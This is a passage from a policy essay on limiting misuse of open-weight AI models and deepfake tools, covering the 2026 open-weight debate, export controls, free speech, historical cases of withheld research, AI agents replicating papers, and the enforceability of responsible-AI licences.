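In July 2026 the argument about legal limits turned to the most capable open-weight language models, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 by distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government could sanction Chinese developers of open models. The Commerce Department had earlier considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence.

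The open letter from Nvidia and other companies responded to these threats. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft jointly led the effort. The signatories accepted that modified models are hard to trace or reverse, but argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to pay for shared computing and datasets, avoid "premature restrictions", and deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules. OpenAI signed within days, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had just reported that OpenAI shared Anthropic's opposing position. This left Anthropic as the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

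Anthropic published its position on 27 July. In it, Amodei denied ever asking for a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

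Amodei's main disagreement with the letter was about evidence. Amodei rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Amodei wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

Critics of the closed laboratories suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and compulsory testing would cost a small developer proportionately more. Exempting less capable models addresses part of the worry. A commentary in Tech Policy Press also criticised the letter. It agreed that a ban would be a terrible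 idea, but said this was no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce foreseeable risks.

The two camps were closer than the publicity suggested, since neither wanted a ban. The main open question was whether the law should require tests before release. Such a requirement would make little difference to sexual deepfakes, because the tests that Amodei proposed concern cyberattacks, biology and whether models behave as intended. A threshold based on general capability would also exempt most image generators and every adapter.

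### Export controls

Export controls depend heavily on having someone to give orders to. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. No official could have had Kimi K3 switched off in this way once people had downloaded it. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

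One such point is the hardware needed to train a large model. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security announced restrictions on using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

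Controls on the models themselves would be far more intrusive, because a developer would have to check who was downloading the files. An article in Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse at home. Chip controls can slow down a company that trains a frontier model, but a DreamBooth user needs only a cheap rented computer.

### Free speech

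The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, also limits American legislators. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, but the State Department refused permission under its export rules. According to an account in Lawfare, a district court ruled for Bernstein, holding that both the academic paper and the source code were speech. The export rule was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow.

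Legal writers disagree about whether this reasoning extends to weights, which are files of billions of numbers that nobody can read, unlike source code, which people can read and use to explain ideas to one another. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, though they would still treat limits on open release as a form of prior restraint. According to another essay in Lawfare, language models are themselves a kind of pure speech, because people make them out of expression, and they deserve the strongest protection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the answer is unclear and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections from the start.

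The protection is thus strongest for papers and code, where research norms apply most directly. A law requiring a permit to publish the DreamBooth paper or XavierXiao's script would probably fail in an American court, but a conference can ask for an ethics review. A law that punishes someone after they distribute an adapter made for abuse is much easier to defend, because nobody has to seek permission first and guilt depends on the person's intent.

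### Anonymity and borders

Legal authorities have powers that research communities lack. A court can order a website to reveal who is behind an account, the police can search a computer, and a regulator can fine a company that has ignored moral appeals. A developer who pays for careful testing under a voluntary norm may also lose customers to a competitor who does not, but a law can require both to pay for it.

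Legal limits work best against people the authorities can identify. Companies have addresses and bank accounts, but many uploaders are known only by a username, and people who train adapters at home may leave no trace that would give the police a reason to search. Anonymity is therefore a reason to expect less from law, but it doesn't favor norms, which wouldn't reach these people either.

Another difficulty is that legislation is slow. The British government published its plan for the image-generator offence in February 2025, and 18 months later the offence was still not in force. A tool like DreamBooth can spread much faster. Broad wording helps, since the word "thing" will cover tools that nobody has invented yet.

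The law is harder to enforce across borders. The British offence applies to UK nationals and companies even when they act abroad, but a foreign developer who publishes an illegal generator from another country faces little risk of prosecution unless that country has a similar law and is willing to enforce it. The ban on possession partly makes up for this. British police may have no way to arrest the person who made the tool, but anyone in Britain who knowingly downloads it will be breaking the law once the offence takes effect.

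## Does holding back or withdrawing a tool reduce misuse?

Holding back a tool may spare some victims by delaying misuse, provided the delay doesn't hinder defenders more than attackers. A toolmaker can do this without waiting for a new law, and it affects users in every country at once. Many developers think it is futile because somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and a substitute usually does appear eventually. An engineer rebuilt DreamBooth, for example, within days.

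### Who gains from publication

Publishing risky research can help people prevent misuse as well as commit it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for judging which effect is larger.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they could get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. A government with its own AI researchers may be able to discover the result without help, and someone who can't install a program couldn't apply it.

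Whom a release helps depends on what the maker publishes. An original idea helps strong research teams that hadn't thought of it. Code mainly helps weaker programmers, since strong ones could write it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A maker who publishes a paper but withholds the code therefore mostly holds back less skilled programmers, and only until a better one writes and shares a version.

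Defenders benefit from a publication if they learn something new from it and can act on it. To act, they need an effective countermeasure and a way to get it to everyone at risk. A warning is useless when the danger is already obvious. For example, people already know that face-swapping exists, so releasing another face-swapping program doesn't alert them to it.

Shevlane and Dafoe leave out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so research that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing. They also refuse to factor in the chance that another researcher will publish the same result. They suggest that researchers instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

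This is a sensible way to choose a norm, because a norm applies to a whole field, but it is poor at predicting what one laboratory's restraint will achieve. If five laboratories have the same result and four publish it, the fifth protects almost nobody by withholding it.

### Why software security is a poor guide

Both sides of the early debate about releasing AI models often borrowed ideas from computer security. When OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, a student who helped publish a copy of GPT-2, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, compared his team's immediate release of a language model to security research, where experts need access to dangerous tools to guard against them.

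Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing software flaws often improves security, but for reasons that seldom apply to AI. Programmers can usually repair a flaw quickly. Attackers also have a good chance of finding it themselves, since finding a flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Weaknesses outside software can be much harder to repair.

| Weakness | Can defenders fix it? | How would the fix spread? |
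| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw in a program | Yes, often within weeks | Automatic updates |
| Flaw in master-key locks, published in 2003 | Only by giving up master keys, which are useful | Building by building, at the owners' expense |
| Faked voices on the telephone | Not fully, because people recognise each other by voice | Millions of people would have to change a habit |

The last row comes from a case in which criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive. AI imitates what people do, so its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits, which nobody can fix with a software patch.

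Shevlane and Dafoe question a common argument for publishing models, that it helps defenders build detectors for their output. They doubt that this help is enough. Grover's developers found that when a detector filtered the fake news articles the model generated, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Even an accurate detector may be impractical. Catching faked voices, for example, might mean monitoring everyone's telephone calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more to promote misuse than to prevent it.

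This conclusion fits sexual deepfakes better than AI systems that find software flaws, because defenders can use those systems to find and patch the flaws first.

### The graphite measurements of 1940

A famous case of scientists trying to withhold results comes from nuclear physics. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried in early 1939 to stop physicists from publishing work on nuclear chain reactions because he feared that Nazi Germany would use it to build a bomb. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused.

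The French team had several reasons to publish, including a belief in open science and a fear of losing credit and funding. They also thought that laboratories everywhere were working on the same question, and a news report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the answer. In fact, only one other group, at Columbia University, was doing a similar experiment, and it had agreed to wait. The French team's mistaken belief that the result would come out anyway contributed to their decision to publish in April. Their paper prompted scientists in Germany to write to the authorities about uranium and helped start official research in Britain.

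Szilard had more success a year later. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. In April 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but he complied after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked too. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite and measured much higher absorption. Germany gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

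Later research makes this less likely. Park, Herzele and Koeth recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). Bothe's graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The Americans eventually made purer graphite from an unusually clean petroleum coke found in Pennsylvania, but German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. The German army knew about the boron when it rejected graphite in February 1942, but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Fermi's figure was close to the modern value, though Park and colleagues think this was probably luck, because his experiment also had errors.

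At least one German group was therefore able to repeat the measurement, and did so within nine months, though it drew the wrong conclusion about carbon. The physicists working on reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union paid little attention to graphite at first. Germany never built a working reactor, so the outcome Szilard feared did not occur, but the secrecy probably had little to do with it. Publication might have led German physicists to look for impurities sooner, but they would still have needed clean coke.

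The case is better evidence that scientists can keep a secret. In the summer of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government help. Breit was helped by the war and by the fact that nearly every important paper went through a few journals. AI researchers can post a paper or a model online without asking an editor.

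### The bird flu papers

The two bird flu papers of 2011, which a US advisory board first wanted to censor and then approved, came from groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. According to the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the groups worked independently and used "well-known techniques". Other well-equipped flu laboratories could probably have done the work too.

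The dispute delayed the papers by about half a year. Kawaoka's appeared in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June, as Nature's *Freeze on mutant flu research set to thaw* (2012) reported. In January 2012 flu researchers had also agreed to pause experiments that might produce more strains of this kind, and the pause lasted a year. It was voluntary, so it could not restrain anyone unwilling to cooperate. virology.ws' *End of moratorium on influenza H5N1 research* (2013) called the pause an ill-conceived attempt to calm public concern and argued that resuming the work would help explain how flu spreads.

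Nobody is known to have used either paper in an attack. This isn't evidence that withholding prevented one, because the journals published both papers in full. It is also only weak evidence that publication was safe. If the papers created a 1% chance of an attack each year, there would still be an 87% chance of no attack in the 14 years since 2012. By contrast, sexual deepfakes are common enough for researchers to notice fairly quickly whether a release has increased their number.

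### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 is the closest of the historical cases to an open AI training tool. OpenAI announced it in February 2019. Because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, OpenAI released the four versions from smallest to largest over nine months, ending in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learned between releases.

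At least four other teams did not wait for OpenAI and made a model of this kind within nine months. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but decided against it after talking to researchers. Two students at Brown University published their version, partly to show that it could be done. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, and Salesforce built a similar model called CTRL. There may have been more, because OpenAI could not find out the status of most attempts to replicate its work. The Munich student's decision shows that a norm can influence people who have no obligation to follow it, but it took only the two Brown students to make a copy public.

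OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse and saw people discussing it, mostly because of the press coverage, but found no evidence that they had carried it out. Discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring could not rule out misuse by skilled criminals or governments, several of which had experimented with language models.

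OpenAI observed no misuse, but that doesn't show that it prevented any. Its monitoring also found no direct misuse of the smaller versions, which anyone could download, so it is hard to credit the delay of the largest version with preventing much. The largest version was also not much more persuasive than the next one down. When researchers at Cornell University showed people hand-picked fake news articles, readers found those from the second-smallest version credible about 66% of the time, and those from each of the two largest versions about 75% of the time.

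The delay did give defenders time to work. By November OpenAI had a detector that recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy. But accuracy depended on how users generated the text, and a simpler detector was only 76% accurate after fine-tuning changed the model's style. Four outside organisations also studied the model under agreements with OpenAI, looking at extremism, disinformation, bias and detection.

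A staged release also depends on nobody leaking the weights. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI opened a hosted version, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). That left almost no time to learn from the first stage.

### Datasets that stayed in use after withdrawal

Withdrawing a tool is harder than holding it back, because people already have copies. In April 2019 the creators of two datasets took them offline after critics raised ethical concerns. MS-Celeb-1M, from Microsoft, contained photographs of faces, and DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined hundreds of papers to see what happened after the withdrawals.

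| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original data still available | Yes, from two other sites | None found |
| Derived datasets still available | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories offering models trained on the data | 20 | None found |
| Uses in 2020 papers, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

Multiplying the sample by five suggests roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in papers from the year after withdrawal. Most of these uses were through derived datasets. Peng and colleagues call such material "runaway data". In a blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they note that many of the later papers using DukeMTMC appeared at the field's most prestigious conferences.

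Part of the problem was that the creators never clearly told people to stop using the data. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which sounds like a routine reason. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research rules, but not through any official channel. When Microsoft took down its site, it also removed the official copy of the licence, which prohibited redistributing the data.

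Use might have been even higher without the withdrawal, so these figures do not show that it had no effect. But the people in this study were researchers who published under their own names, and a norm should have influenced them more easily than almost anyone else. People who make sexual deepfakes in private have far less reason to delete a file because its maker regrets releasing it. A clear public explanation might have persuaded more researchers to stop using the data, and would have given conferences a reason to reject papers that used it.

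### How well AI agents rebuild published work

Withholding code delays misuse only while the code is hard to rebuild from the paper. AI agents, which can write and run programs with little supervision, are making rebuilding easier. *PaperBench* (2025) was an early test of whether they could replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the best agent scored 27% on such work, compared with 41% for human researchers.

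A more recent test, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), separates papers by what their authors released. It gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and had them reproduce one central result from each within a fixed computing budget.

| Released with the paper | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
| --- | --- |
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
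| No code, though the data were public | 15% |

Missing code still seems to be a serious obstacle, although some of the gap may exist because the three groups contain different papers. Three of the four agents ran on open-weight models, which makes the results particularly relevant to misuse because someone can run these models without a provider watching. None of the agents used the strongest closed models. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so agents that kept trying longer might do better.

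The agents are also improving quickly. Falck, Sabri and colleagues trained a fairly small model called Faraday to recreate a figure from a paper within an hour, using a fraction of one graphics processor (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026). Faraday, which used GPT-5.5 as a coding assistant, beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of tasks in fields it had not trained on. Developers can therefore train models to replicate research, and they can also share the skill. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) provides instructions that equip two widely used coding agents for this work, along with twelve examples.

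Papers in other sciences are harder for agents to reproduce. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested agents on 93 papers from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% of the available marks on average but fully reproduced only 14% of the papers. All of the tasks ran on computers, so the results provide little evidence about whether agents could help someone carry out a laboratory experiment.

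These tests set a higher standard than most abusers need to meet. An agent fails if its result doesn't match the published one closely enough, but someone who wants to make fake images only needs a working program. With code but no weights, the best agent in Salunkhe and colleagues' study reproduced 27% of papers, but it got at least a partial result on 67%. The tests also allowed only one attempt per paper, while a person can keep trying.

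Agents have already become good at running published code, which is easier than rebuilding missing code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that no agent scored above 21% on the hardest tasks in one benchmark in 2024, but a newer model had reached 78% by late 2025. If agents improve as quickly at rebuilding missing code, withholding it will soon delay misuse very little. Papers will also become more useful to unskilled people, who previously had to wait for somebody to write a program. Withholding the weights of an expensive model should remain more effective, because an agent can write the training software but cannot pay for the computers.

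### A simple model of delay

A simple calculation shows how the arguments about delay and defence fit together. The harm that a maker averts by holding back a tool equals the rate of misuse multiplied by the delay, minus the defensive benefit lost in the same period. Let *m* be the number of harmful acts per month that publication would add, *d* the number per month that it would help defenders prevent, and *T* the number of months before someone else releases an equivalent tool. Then:

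harm averted = *mT* − *dT* = (*m* − *d*) × *T*

The numbers below are invented, and each column treats every harmful act as equally serious.

| Made-up figures | Method for copying a person's likeness | Tool for finding software flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful acts added per month (*m*) | 100 | 40 |
| Harmful acts prevented per month (*d*) | 10 | 60 |
| Delay in months (*T*) | 6 | 6 |
| Harm averted by holding back | 540 acts | −120 acts |
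| Verdict | Hold back | Publish |

Holding back the likeness method prevents 540 harmful acts, but holding back the flaw-finding tool results in 120 more harmful acts than publishing it would, because defenders lose more than attackers do.

In this model, a shorter delay makes the decision matter less but never turns a good decision into a bad one. If an AI agent rebuilt the likeness method in half a month, holding it back would prevent only 45 harmful acts. That might not be enough to justify what artists and researchers would lose, which the model leaves out. The inevitability claim therefore amounts to saying that *T* is small, while people who compare AI with software security are claiming that *d* is large.

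*m* is the tool's marginal risk, so it excludes misuse that would have happened with other tools. It may have been close to zero for GPT-2 in 2019, in which case even a long delay would have prevented little misuse. It could be large for a method that lets people target private individuals for the first time.

### What data would settle the matter

No historical case has measurements of all three quantities. The delay is the easiest to measure. Researchers could take a large sample of papers, some with code and some without, and record when the first working copy of each appeared and how much it cost to make. Tests of AI agents would be more informative if researchers also recorded whether the result was usable, even when it did not match the paper.

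To estimate how much misuse a release adds, researchers would need to know which tools abusers used. Court records and seized computers could show whether offenders had the original tool, a copy or a commercial app. Monthly reports of abuse before and after a release would also help, but only alongside figures for rival tools, since some users will have switched tools. The defensive benefit is the hardest to measure, because researchers would have to work out which detectors, repairs or warnings depended on the publication and how much harm they prevented.

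A conference could test whether delaying release reduces misuse by choosing papers with a modest risk of misuse and randomly assigning their code to immediate release or a six-month delay. Researchers could then count the independent copies and reported abuses in each group. Simply comparing withheld tools with published ones would be misleading, because makers tend to withhold the tools they consider most dangerous.

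## Do use restrictions in licences bind the people they are meant for?

A developer who cannot recall a tool can still forbid certain uses of it, for example through a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). For a ban to restrain a third party, it has to reach that person, a court has to be willing to enforce it, and someone has to sue. So far, the bans are usually not passed on with the tool, their legal force is doubtful, and developers have hardly tried to enforce them.

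### How terms get lost

Licence drift is the loss of licence terms as people reuse data, models and software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* by following licences from datasets to models on Hugging Face, and then to applications on GitHub. They catalogued 1.6 million models but searched for uses of only the 9,112 with more than 20 likes. They looked for Python programs that named each model, then analysed the code to exclude names that appeared only in comments. They found 6,999 of these models in use, in about 136,000 software repositories.

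Only 0.4% of applications that used a model with a RAIL or similar licence carried a licence of that kind themselves. Permissive licences made up 91% of the licences on the applications.

Losses also compound as datasets are used to make models and models to make applications. Non-commercial licences survived 20.7% of the steps from dataset to model and 6.7% of the steps from model to application. If the two steps are independent, the chance of a non-commercial licence surviving both is 0.207 × 0.067, or about 1.4%.

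*Don't Trust the Label*, by Jewitt's group, examined 232,270 complete chains from dataset to model to application. Use restrictions survived 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model, but nearly all of them disappeared between model and application. StarCoder, a widely used coding model, has a licence with use restrictions, but 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped that licence. Copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require derivatives to stay under the same terms, did much better at this last step. Software developers have decades of experience with copyleft and tools that check for it, so terms probably get passed on more often where people are already in the habit of doing so.

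| Type of licence | Source | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application | Product of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-commercial | Jewitt and colleagues | 20.7% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| Use restrictions | *Don't Trust the Label* | 55.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| Copyleft | *Don't Trust the Label* | 0.9% | 39.0% | 0.4% |
| Permissive | Jewitt and colleagues | 82.8% | 91.9% | 76.1% |

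The products are only rough estimates. A licence type can disappear at the model and reappear at the application by coincidence, for instance when a programmer chooses the MIT licence out of habit and the dataset had it too. This may be why permissive licences survived from end to end in 95.1% of the later study's chains, well above the product in the table. The two studies also differ tenfold on how often use restrictions reach an application (0.4% against 4.2%). The later study covered only models whose makers disclose their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, which may explain some of the gap.

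Often there is no licence to pass on. In the later study, 62.3% of the chains included at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence. The owner of an unlicensed item keeps all rights by default, whatever licence the next person in the chain attaches to it.

Developers often leave out even the little that permissive licences require. Anyone who shares a work under the MIT or Apache licence must include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Among applications that used a model with both the text and a notice, only 5.75% kept the model's notice. By contrast, 74% of applications included both the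 text and a notice for their own licence, so the poor practice seems to be concentrated on Hugging Face. The audit did not cover use restrictions, but people who leave out a short permissive licence will probably not take more care over a long list of forbidden uses.

### Lost terms are not forbidden uses

All three audits measured how often licence terms were dropped, and none checked what the applications did. A program that transcribes meetings may omit its model's ban on impersonation without ever being used to impersonate anyone, and someone who makes sexual deepfakes at home may keep a complete copy of the licence. The audits also covered software on GitHub, not the adapters on Civitai, so their percentages do not apply directly to deepfake models.

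A different licence on an application does not prove a breach either. Jewitt and colleagues note that licences with use restrictions commonly let developers put their own code under other terms, provided they include the original terms. The security company CrowdStrike, for example, reproduces terms from Meta's Llama licence in its product documentation.

The scanning program that Jewitt and colleagues used could detect several licences in one repository, so it should have found a copy of the original terms in a licence or notice file. It would have missed terms in a separate manual. Many applications don't contain the model, but use a line of code to download the weights from Hugging Face when the program runs. Their developers may not be distributing the model, and so may have had no terms to pass on.

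The number of violations depends heavily on the rules for counting them. Jewitt and colleagues classed 35.5% of the links from model to application as violations, but only 3.2% when they used the EU's compatibility rules, which were not designed for AI licences. In the first count, 85% of the violations involved a model with use restrictions and an application with a permissive licence. They also found that the application's developer could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence. Most of the violations are probably careless labelling by people who intend no harm.

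Careless labelling still matters, because people who download the application never learn what the model's maker has forbidden. Supporters of RAILs hope the licences will gradually establish a norm, which is difficult if almost nobody downstream sees them. Omitting the terms also makes them harder to enforce in court against later users.

### Can anyone own a model's weights?

A software licence normally gets its force from copyright. The owner can forbid all copying, so they can also permit it on conditions, and someone who copies the software in breach of a condition infringes the copyright. An American appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source licences in 2008. Copyright also binds people who never agreed to the licence, including those who get a copy from someone else.

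Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights probably have no copyright, for two reasons:

1. American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and will not register an image that the machine alone produced. Training is similar, because people choose the data and the method but an algorithm sets each of the billions of numbers.
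2. Copyright does not cover a procedure or a method of operation. Weights are a set of instructions for turning inputs into outputs, so a court may well see them as purely functional.

Courts protect compiled programs, which are also long strings of numbers that nobody can read. Henderson and Lemley distinguish these programs from weights because a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. The distinction seems sound, though a judge might be reluctant to leave a model that cost millions of dollars without protection. Their analysis concerns American law, but they cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about weights in Canada and the EU.

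Claiming copyright in the training data would not help developers much. They usually own little of the material they train on, and collecting everything available on the internet takes too little creativity for the collection to get its own copyright. Developers have a stronger copyright claim in the software that runs a model, but users can switch to other software that does the same job.

Unlike a model, training code is written by people. Henderson and Lemley think it may well qualify for copyright, so a use restriction in a DreamBooth script could have a firmer legal basis than the same restriction on a model. The restriction would still not help against people who only download a finished adapter.

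Even if copyright did cover model weights, it might not be enough to enforce use restrictions. American courts distinguish between conditions on the permission to copy, which an owner can enforce through copyright, and other promises in a licence, which an owner can enforce only through contract law. In 2010 another appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. A ban on harassing people with a model's output has little to do with copying the model. A developer might therefore have to rely on contract law to enforce the clauses that matter most to victims.

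### Contracts and strangers

A contract requires some form of agreement, but American courts generally enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button. They are less likely to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. Meta and Stability AI require people to click to accept the terms before downloading Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official pages, so anyone who downloads the models there has probably made a contract.

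But people often download models from someone other than the developer. Suppose a student accepts the terms for an image model, fine-tunes it, and uploads the result with an MIT label, without mentioning the restrictions. A stranger downloads that version and uses it to make sexual images of a colleague. The developer may have a claim against the student for leaving out the terms. Henderson and Lemley write that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't," so the developer probably has no claim against the stranger, who never agreed to the terms.

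A RAIL is meant to solve this by requiring everyone who shares the model to bind the next recipient to the same terms. One person who leaves out the terms can free everyone further down the chain, and the audits suggest that many people do leave them out. American courts sometimes enforce restrictions against later recipients of an object or a piece of software, but they dislike restrictions on things that the person imposing them does not own. If nobody owns the weights, there may be no property for the restrictions to attach to.

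### When federal law overrides a contract

In the United States, federal law may also prevent a licence's use restrictions from being enforced. Contracts are mainly a matter of state law, and under a rule called preemption, federal copyright law overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that has no copyright. If Congress decided that anyone may copy a fact, a company should not be able to forbid copying it through the terms on its website.

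Federal appeals courts disagree about how far preemption reaches into contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that contracts differ from copyright because they bind only the people who agree to them. Under this approach, most licence terms survive. The Second Circuit has applied preemption more broadly. In 2022 it rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had broken its terms by copying the transcriptions. The court held that Genius, which did not own the lyrics, was trying to use a contract to control copying.

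Under a second form of preemption, a court can refuse to enforce a contract that would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California used it to reject an attempt by the social network X to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts. The judge objected that X was creating a private copyright system through terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users. A developer that attaches its own rules to weights it does not own could face the same objection.

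Restrictions on misuse are more likely to survive in court than most other licence terms. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be most hostile to clauses that stop people from using one model to build a competitor, because these closely resemble control over copying. A ban on impersonation protects privacy and reputation, which copyright is not meant to protect. The judge in the *X Corp.* case also said that copyright law should not override state privacy laws. So a short, specific ban on sexual images of real people might well be upheld, while a vague ban on "misinformation" would be more vulnerable.

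### What a developer could win

A developer who won a lawsuit over a breached licence would not necessarily gain much. Compensation for a broken contract normally depends on the loss to the party who sues, but most of the harm from a deepfake falls on the person depicted. Henderson and Lemley think damages would be hard to calculate and unlikely to protect the developer's interests. A defendant who is a private individual or a tiny business may also have little money to pay them.

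Other laws do not fill the gap. Suppose a developer releases an image model with a filter for sexual content, and a user removes the filter to make sexual deepfakes. The developer might try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. But the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people do not break this law merely by misusing something they were allowed to access. Someone who has lawfully downloaded a model is allowed to access all of it, including the filter.

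The case for enforceability is strongest in a narrower set of situations than the licences cover. One example would be a company with known premises that clicked to accept a model's terms, then sold an app for making sexual deepfakes of real people despite a specific ban. The company could not claim that it wasn't a party to the contract, and a court that followed the *ProCD* approach would probably not find the ban preempted. Henderson and Lemley concede that such terms might be enforceable. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel bound by contracts even when the law would not enforce them.

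This argument is convincing for companies and people who want to follow the rules. AI researchers take licence terms seriously. According to one news report, a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained a model on the output of OpenAI's GPT-4, which OpenAI's terms restricted. Google denied that it had done this. But the argument does not cover an anonymous person who downloads an altered copy that comes without the terms.

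Unenforceable terms can also do harm. The terms for Meta's Llama 3.2 forbid users from circumventing its safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research. A careful researcher who wants to test those measures may give up the project, while an abuser ignores the terms. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid, because companies write terms in their own interest and without public oversight.

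A law can also strengthen a licence term. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden markers in the images and other media their systems make. If they license a system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the marking function. A provider that learns that a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the Act itself requires the licensee to stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much for open-weight models, because a licensee has little incentive to comply if nobody enforces the term. Still, the duty to stop comes from the statute, so it is probably stronger than a clause a developer wrote alone.

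### What developers have done about violations

Developers have had many chances to test their licences in court. Stable Diffusion's terms prohibit using it to harass people, and thousands of people have used it to make sexual deepfakes. Yet Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer who had sued over a breach of use restrictions. San Francisco's lawsuit against nudification websites did not rely on licences either, although some of the sites used modified open models.

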